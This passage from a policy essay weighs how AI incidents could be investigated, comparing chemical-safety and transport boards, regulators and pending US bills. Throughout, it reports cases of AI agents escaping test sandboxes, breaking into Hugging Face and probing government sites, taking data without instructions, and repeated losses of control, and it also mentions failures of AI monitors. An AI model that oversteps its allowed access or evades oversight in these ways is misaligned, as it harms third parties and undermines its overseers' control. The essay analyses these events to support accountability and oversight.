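StateScoop's *Should states treat AI incidents like aviation accidents, and investigate?* describes a guide from the Aspen Policy Academy, which trains people who want to influence policy. The guide proposes basing AI incident investigations in Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. The office runs a programme that exempts selected companies from some state rules while it watches how their AI products perform. If one of these products caused harm, officials, developers and industry experts would investigate together. Companies in the programme would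 sign a pledge to publish the findings.

Michelle Sipics, the fellow who wrote the guide, used aviation and healthcare as models and wants the work to focus on causes rather than enforcement. The pledge is a good idea because neither California nor New York requires anyone to publish an account of what caused a particular incident. But the office that chose a company for the programme and relaxed the rules for that company would also help judge what went wrong. The office also has some role in promoting the industry, and Vuorio and colleagues wanted investigators kept separate from promotion.

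Croxton and colleagues propose a voluntary reporting hub, rather than a full investigator, at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that develops technical standards but doesn't enforce them. They compare it to the confidential aviation reporting system that NASA runs for the regulator so that pilots can admit mistakes without writing to the agency that issues licences. The hub's staff could follow up credible reports of threats and share them with other agencies. Croxton and colleagues estimate the cost at $10 million to $25 million a year. The CSB's whole budget falls within that range, although the hub would mostly collect and analyse reports.

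### The bills in Congress

Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, is the sponsor of the AI Incident Reporting Act, which is dated 25 June 2026 and went to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce (LegiScan, *AI Incident Reporting Act*, 2026). Moran thinks a separate bill on reporting could pass faster than a broad AI law, according to PYMNTS's *House Republican Introduces Bill Requiring AI Firms to Report Serious Safety Incidents* (2026).

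The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) would require developers of models that the Secretary of Commerce designates as risky to report within seven days. The list of reportable matters is much broader than California's. It includes a model that tries to evade oversight or resist being shut down, even if nobody is hurt, and near misses in which luck, rather than the developer's safeguards, prevented serious harm. It also includes some matters that would not usually be called incidents, such as the discovery that a model could help someone build a biological weapon.

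The Secretary could subpoena documents, question people under oath and conduct investigations, but only to enforce the reporting law. Officials could find out whether a company had reported a model's escape on time, and fine it up to $2 million a day if it had not. The bill gives them no comparable power to find out why the model escaped. The reports would be exempt from freedom of information laws. The Secretary would have to inform congressional leaders about them, within 48 hours if the danger was continuing, but would not have to publish the cause of an incident.

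Moran's bill does borrow a protection from accident investigation. Nobody could use a report as evidence against the developer that submitted it. Governments could not use the information to regulate that developer or punish it for the incident, though they could still act on evidence they obtained independently. This resembles the Dutch protection for witnesses, but the clause would not protect an individual engineer named in a report, whereas British law protects individuals but not the company.

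Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced a much larger bill, the FRONTIER Act, in July 2026. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* lists it as pending in committee. According to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, the bill would require incidents to be reported within 72 hours, while a draft from the month before allowed 15 days. Unlike California's law, it would count any loss of control of a frontier model as a critical safety incident, even if no one is injured.

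*FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) describes a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would write the rules, receive the incident reports, and license and oversee the private organisations that assess the largest developers. The Under Secretary would therefore receive reports of incidents to which their own rules may have contributed.

The private assessors would not be neutral investigators either. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) requires them to be independent of the AI industry. But an assessor could lose its licence if a model it had approved turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had already identified the problem and recommended a sufficient remedy. After a serious incident, it would therefore have a strong interest in showing that it had missed nothing.

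Trahan has since revised the bill, and Obernolte is not formally a sponsor of the new version. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare it with two newer proposals:

- **The MONITOR Act**, which Senator Adam Schiff announced on 3 December 2026, would require government approval before a company released an advanced model.
- **The SAFE AI Act**, a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before use. It would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against other people.

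All three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. Hashim and colleagues mention no separate investigation body in any of them. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, lists incident reporting, civil penalties and emergency powers among the main elements of the SAFE AI Act. Under that Act the government would probably know a lot about a model before anything went wrong, as HSE's specialists know the plants they inspect. It would also be investigating a model that it had tested and accepted itself.

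Smaller measures are also limited to reporting. *H.R. 9333, AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act*, a summary by House Science Committee Republicans, describes a bill for a voluntary programme at NIST to collect reports of AI flaws and failures. None of these measures is law. In mid-September, Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) found that none of the eleven had reached a vote of the full House.

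The most likely exception to this pattern is a cybersecurity bill. In *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in November that members of both parties had proposed a board covering both cybersecurity and AI. How closely it would resemble the CSB depends on who appointed its members and whether it could compel evidence and had its own investigators. A board created by an act of Congress would be harder to abolish than the Cyber Safety Review Board was, but a President could still leave its seats empty, as has happened at the CSB.

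## How would each design handle AI incidents?

Congress could create an AI board by copying the CSB's founding law almost word for word, but parts of it would not fit AI incidents. For example, the CSB may enter any property where a qualifying chemical release occurred. If an AI agent running in a data centre in one state breaks into a company's computers in another, it is unclear which property would count as the site of the incident.

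### What differs from a chemical plant

After an AI incident, the developer usually holds most of the evidence: logs of what the model did, the exact version of the model, records of how the company trained it, and messages between staff. Outsiders may not know that anything happened, whereas firefighters, police and neighbours can see much of the evidence at the site of an explosion.

In July 2026, experimental OpenAI models escaped the closed environment where the company was testing them and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and tools. According to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it with its own tests. Hugging Face's records could show what the intruder had done, but only OpenAI's could show why. Wei and Heim had expected knowledge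 of AI incidents to be scattered along the supply chain in this way. They cite a study of an emergency room in which staff reports identified the most new incidents, but patients, families and the hospital's risk managers also helped find some.

Digital evidence is also easy to lose. A group of state attorneys general demanded in a letter that OpenAI preserve its documents, data and communications about the July incident, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

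AI investigators have one advantage over those who investigated the explosion of Shell's reactor, who could not repeat it to check their explanation. If the developer has saved the exact version of the model, investigators can run it again hundreds of times under the same conditions. But a model's behaviour varies from run to run, and further training changes the model. How much investigators can reconstruct will depend on what the developer chose to save. This is inference, since no investigation body has yet published a full account of a frontier model's escape.

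A single model may also serve banks, hospitals and software companies, so the same flaw can cause trouble in all of them. Wei and Heim compare this with agricultural pesticides, which harm people in so many places that reports come from farm workers, poison control centres, doctors, laboratories and state governments. The summer's incidents were similarly scattered. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) describes OpenAI agents that found developer keys for Department of Education data, and others that took public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere without instructions to do so. An investigator responsible for just one of these organisations would have seen a single odd incident.

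The location of a refinery accident largely determines who investigates it. Schelfhout and colleagues explain that DSB investigators can work abroad only under a treaty, a European directive or the law of the country concerned. Aviation has Annex 13, under which the DSB led the investigation of a crash in Ukraine. AI has no equivalent, so a Dutch inquiry into an American model would depend heavily on what the company agreed to hand over.

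Few people outside the developers have the expertise to examine a frontier model. Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, reports that METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, told Congress that many frontier developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they are testing. When this monitoring fails, the investigator has to explain the behaviour of both the monitor and the model being tested. Neither HSE's nor the CSB's process safety specialists could do this.

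Finally, there may be no regulator to lead an investigation or receive its recommendations. The European Union has its AI Office, but Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (August 2026) described the US federal review of new models as voluntary, with no published details. OpenAI has called for mandatory national safety rules and promised to support state laws until Congress acts.

### OpenAI's September pause under each design

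OpenAI described the pause in *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, which EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* summarises. OpenAI's monitors detected that a research model had used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, investigated, and dealt with the security gap. EconoTimes mentions no harm to anyone outside the company.

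OpenAI found the problem, decided to stop, investigated itself, decided when to restart and chose what to publish. Its employees can propose an incident for public disclosure, and if they disagree, the company's Safety Advisory Group decides.

An outside investigator would have questions even about the dates. On 26 September Condon reported that the decision to halt had come hours after OpenAI disclosed the incidents on government websites on the 25th. The November account starts the pause five days earlier. The explanation may be mundane, such as a partial halt that the company later extended, but nobody outside OpenAI is responsible for finding out.

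The table imagines the same event in a country with each kind of investigator, and gives that investigator the powers of its industrial model.

| | Single-sector AI board, like the CSB | AI unit in a multi-sector board, like the DSB | AI regulator, like HSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who would be notified? | The board, if its reporting rule covered near misses | Nobody automatically; the board would probably learn from the press | The regulator, if its reporting rule covered near misses |
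| Who could demand evidence? | The board, by subpoena and written questions | The board, which could enter offices and compel answers | Inspectors, who could also order the company to leave equipment untouched |
| What could it publish? | A full account of the causes, without trade secrets | The same, after the company had commented on a draft | An early alert; a fuller account if it chose, perhaps after a trial |
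| Who could order a change? | Nobody at the board, which could only recommend | Nobody at the board, but the company would have to reply within six months | The regulator |
| Would anyone examine the regulator? | Yes, if there was one | Yes, and the ministries too | Only if someone appointed an outside inquiry |

If a model reached the internet but hurt nobody, the CSB would have no duty to investigate, although its power to study hazards in advance might allow a broader inquiry. California's reporting law has a similar gap. KQED found that the law did not require OpenAI to report even the July break-in, partly because it excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. The Dutch definition of an occurrence would suit AI much better because it includes events that only create a danger.

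Regulator-led investigation has its clearest advantage when a company wants to restart. OpenAI promised to resume "only when we are confident" that it had additional safeguards. A regulator with powers like HSE's could have served a prohibition notice if it saw a risk of serious injury, and OpenAI would then have needed more than its own confidence to resume.

A regulator might also have had a document to check the event against. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published on 28 September, during the pause, argues that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful behaviour. OpenAI calls full safety cases an aspiration, because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is hard to predict. If a regulator had already accepted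 such a document, its staff would have known what OpenAI had promised about internet access, but they would also have had to explain why they had believed the promise.

Neither board could have published a full report in time to affect the restart. The pause lasted 11 days, while a CSB investigation usually takes at least six months. By the time a report appeared, the company might have replaced the model more than once. An AI investigator would need to issue early findings routinely. The DSB can issue them as urgent recommendations, and the British authorities issued theirs ten weeks after Buncefield, though ten weeks might still be too slow for an AI incident.

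California is meanwhile trying another way to obtain evidence. In November it sued OpenAI over the summer's incidents, asking for an injunction and civil penalties. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the company answered subpoenas with blog posts, other public information and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, and that it refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. No court has yet tested these allegations. If they are accurate, the state obtained little despite its power to demand evidence, and a board with the CSB's subpoena power could meet the same resistance.

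A board that could not punish the company might get fuller answers. Dutch and aviation law offer only indirect support for this. They protect witnesses because legislators expected protected witnesses to talk more freely, but nobody has measured how much more they say.

### When an AI tool contributes to harm in a hospital

Suppose a hospital uses an AI tool to draft clinical notes. The tool leaves out a patient's drug allergy, a doctor prescribes that drug, and the patient dies.

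England already has an investigator for this, the Health Services Safety Investigations Body, which has been a no-blame investigator since 2023. It can enter hospitals and require people to provide information, and the law strictly limits whom it may tell what they said. Its investigators would know to ask who should have checked the note, whether the ward had enough staff that night, and why the pharmacy's records did not reveal the mistake. An AI specialist might start with the model and overlook these questions.

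The health investigator should therefore lead, and an AI board should help with questions the hospital cannot answer, such as whether the developer had recently updated the model, whether the omission recurs when investigators run the same version again, and which other hospitals use it. If the tool had behaved as its instructions warned and the hospital had ignored them, the AI board could stay out. It should open its own investigation if the same fault appeared in pharmacies, insurers and care homes, where a health investigator might have no authority.

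Experience with industrial and transport accidents supports this division of work. The law settles whether the NTSB or the CSB leads, so they don't have to negotiate at the scene. The NTSB also didn't need an AI board to reconstruct how Uber's software failed in Tempe. However, that software had one task, and sector investigators would probably need more help with a general-purpose model that the hospital's supplier had bought from another company.

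The harder problem may be noticing that AI was involved. When a patient dies, the hospital may not suspect the software, and the developer may never hear of the death. Wei and Heim suggest separate reporting channels for different groups, and point out that the Federal Aviation Administration runs at least eight voluntary programmes, including ones for pilots, flight attendants, technicians and air traffic controllers. A nurse, a software supplier and a frontier developer would notice different things about the same failure.

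An existing investigator may not stay separate from the regulator. In 2025 the British government announced plans to move the health investigator into the Care Quality Commission, which regulates hospitals. An AI board that assisted the health investigator would then be assisting a regulator, and might be the only independent body in the investigation.

### Would there be enough to investigate?

France worried that a bureau for industrial accidents would have too few cases, but an AI board would be more likely to have too many, at least at first.

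*OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) covers a batch that the company published in mid-September, along with a new internal process for reporting problems. The incidents on government websites followed nine days later. The California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. In July, KQED could name only OpenAI and Anthropic as developers that had disclosed such failures, but in late September Condon wrote that several other AI companies had also done so.

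The figure of 80 is hard to interpret because nobody has published what counted as a loss of control. Some of the events may have been trivial, and many may have had the same cause. The cause can also be an ordinary mistake. Axios reported that Anthropic's models, which gained unauthorised access during testing, had not technically escaped, because the company had accidentally connected them to the internet.

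The hours the DSB spends on investigations give a rough idea of how many staff such a caseload would require. Suppose a board handled 80 incidents in a year, 70 as brief cases, eight as short investigations and two as major ones. If each type of case took as long as it did at the DSB from 2019 to 2023, the work would take about 18,000 to 57,000 hours, or 12 to 38 investigators working 1,500 hours a year each. The CSB has fewer than 50 staff in total. The mix of cases here is a guess. The DSB's hours come mostly from investigations of ships and aircraft, and AI cases might take much more or less time.

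So one developer's near misses could keep a small standing board busy, even before it looked at harm from released products. The number of near misses could fall if developers solved their containment problems. The board could then investigate less serious cases, as the French bureau does, or study a hazard across several companies.

### Staff, secrets and witnesses

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) suggests where investigators might come from. The company has invited four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, to evaluate its models and safeguards. The protocols cover a secure place to work on site, how to settle disputes, what conflicts of interest the assessors must disclose, cool-off periods, and publication. A public board would need rules on these matters too, but it should be able to investigate without a company's invitation.

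In September, before OpenAI announced the programme, Transluce reported that agents apparently belonging to OpenAI had tried and failed to hack a Department of Education website. OpenAI had not confirmed this. Transluce now works inside the company and may be just as outspoken as before, but an outsider can't easily tell.

A public board would have to recruit from the same small group of people, and developers can pay far more than a government. If it excluded everyone who had recently worked for the company under investigation or for a competitor, it might have hardly anyone left. The DSB deals with this by borrowing experts, making them disclose their interests and keeping its own staff in charge. This works in industry partly because a chemist from one company can often judge another's plant with little at stake. But there are only a handful of frontier AI developers, and nearly every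 expert has worked for one of them, competes with them or hopes to be hired by one. A board could recruit experienced investigators from transport and pair them with a few permanent AI specialists who held no shares in AI companies, though nobody has tried this on the necessary scale.

The laws behind the CSB and the DSB already protect trade secrets, but security is a less familiar problem. A precise account of how a model got past its controls could help hackers attack the same software, whereas a report on the Buncefield tank does not help anyone attack a fuel depot.

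Security researchers usually tell a software's maker about a flaw first and publish once a fix is ready. An AI board could publish the causes promptly and hold back the technical details, which it would share with other developers in confidence. The board should hear the company's objections but decide for itself what to withhold, as the DSB does with drafts. Otherwise the company could use security as an excuse to cut embarrassing passages about management, which rarely help an attacker. Investigators should also examine model weights on the company's premises where possible, because a board that kept its own copies would be an obvious target for spies.

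Engineers who set up a failed test would have to talk about their own mistakes. The attorneys general who wrote to OpenAI asked it to protect employees from retaliation for reporting harmful conduct. That would protect an engineer from the employer but not from a lawsuit. The Dutch ban on using witness statements in court would protect engineers more, and it seems especially useful when a state is already suing the company.

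Whether the ban should also cover logs is harder to decide. Dutch law protects flight and voyage recorder data, but a log may be the only evidence that a victim such as Hugging Face could use in court. If courts can use the logs, a developer has some reason to record less. A reasonable compromise would be to protect interviews, let prosecutors and victims use logs, and specify by law which logs developers must keep and for how long. This is an inference from the Dutch rules, and no AI case has tested it.

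### Four places to put the investigator

A single-sector AI board would apply what it learned from one case to the next, as the CSB did with dust explosions. After studying one escaped model, it would presumably recognise the next configuration error sooner. It could also publish findings against a regulator, as the CSB did against OSHA after Texas City. However, it is fairly doubtful that AI failures have enough in common to count as one sector. Models that escape from tests probably do resemble one another, but a missed allergy and a car crash may have little in common beyond the involvement of AI. The board would also be small and easy to abolish or leave without members, and it could not order anyone to stop training a model.

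An AI unit in a multi-sector board would start with legal powers, protections for witnesses, and colleagues who understood hospitals, ships and factories. Its staff could work on other cases when there were few AI ones. The DSB's investigation of the Citrix flaw is direct evidence that such a board can trace a software failure across many organisations. But the DSB has done few digital investigations, and a serious AI incident could crowd out its other work, as COVID-19 did. The United States, where several of the leading developers are based, has no such board, so Congress would have to create one or extend the NTSB's remit far beyond transport.

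An AI regulator is the only one of these bodies that could have kept OpenAI's models switched off in September. Its specialists would know each developer's safeguards before an incident, as HSE's do at major hazard sites. The case against a regulator is that at Maryhill and Texas City, outsiders exposed failures that the regulators had not made public.

The regulator's remit could also be too narrow. Ortega proposes an agency with strong powers, but only over systems that a company has released to the public. The September incident would fall outside that remit, although Ortega suggests that the approach could in principle cover internal use. A related difficulty is that OpenAI has two frameworks. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* depends on legal thresholds for computing power, and its separate Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently. A regulator would tend to check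 whether the company had followed the framework that the law requires, while an independent investigator would be freer to ask whether either was good enough.

The mixed form would leave the investigation with the regulator's staff but put a temporary independent chair over them, as Britain did after Buncefield. A government could set this up quickly and would not have to find enough experts for a permanent board. Buncefield is evidence that the arrangement can expose a regulator's mistakes, though both regulators had seats on the investigation board and the criminal case delayed the full account of the causes.

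For AI, the main weakness is that somebody has to decide to appoint the chair. Ministers could hardly ignore an explosion like Buncefield. A research model that briefly reached the internet leaves nothing for the public to see, and a minister who hears about it weeks later has little reason to act. Lawmakers could address this by requiring a chair to be appointed whenever a developer loses control of a frontier model, whether or not anyone is hurt. With 80 such events at a single company, they would need to set the threshold carefully.
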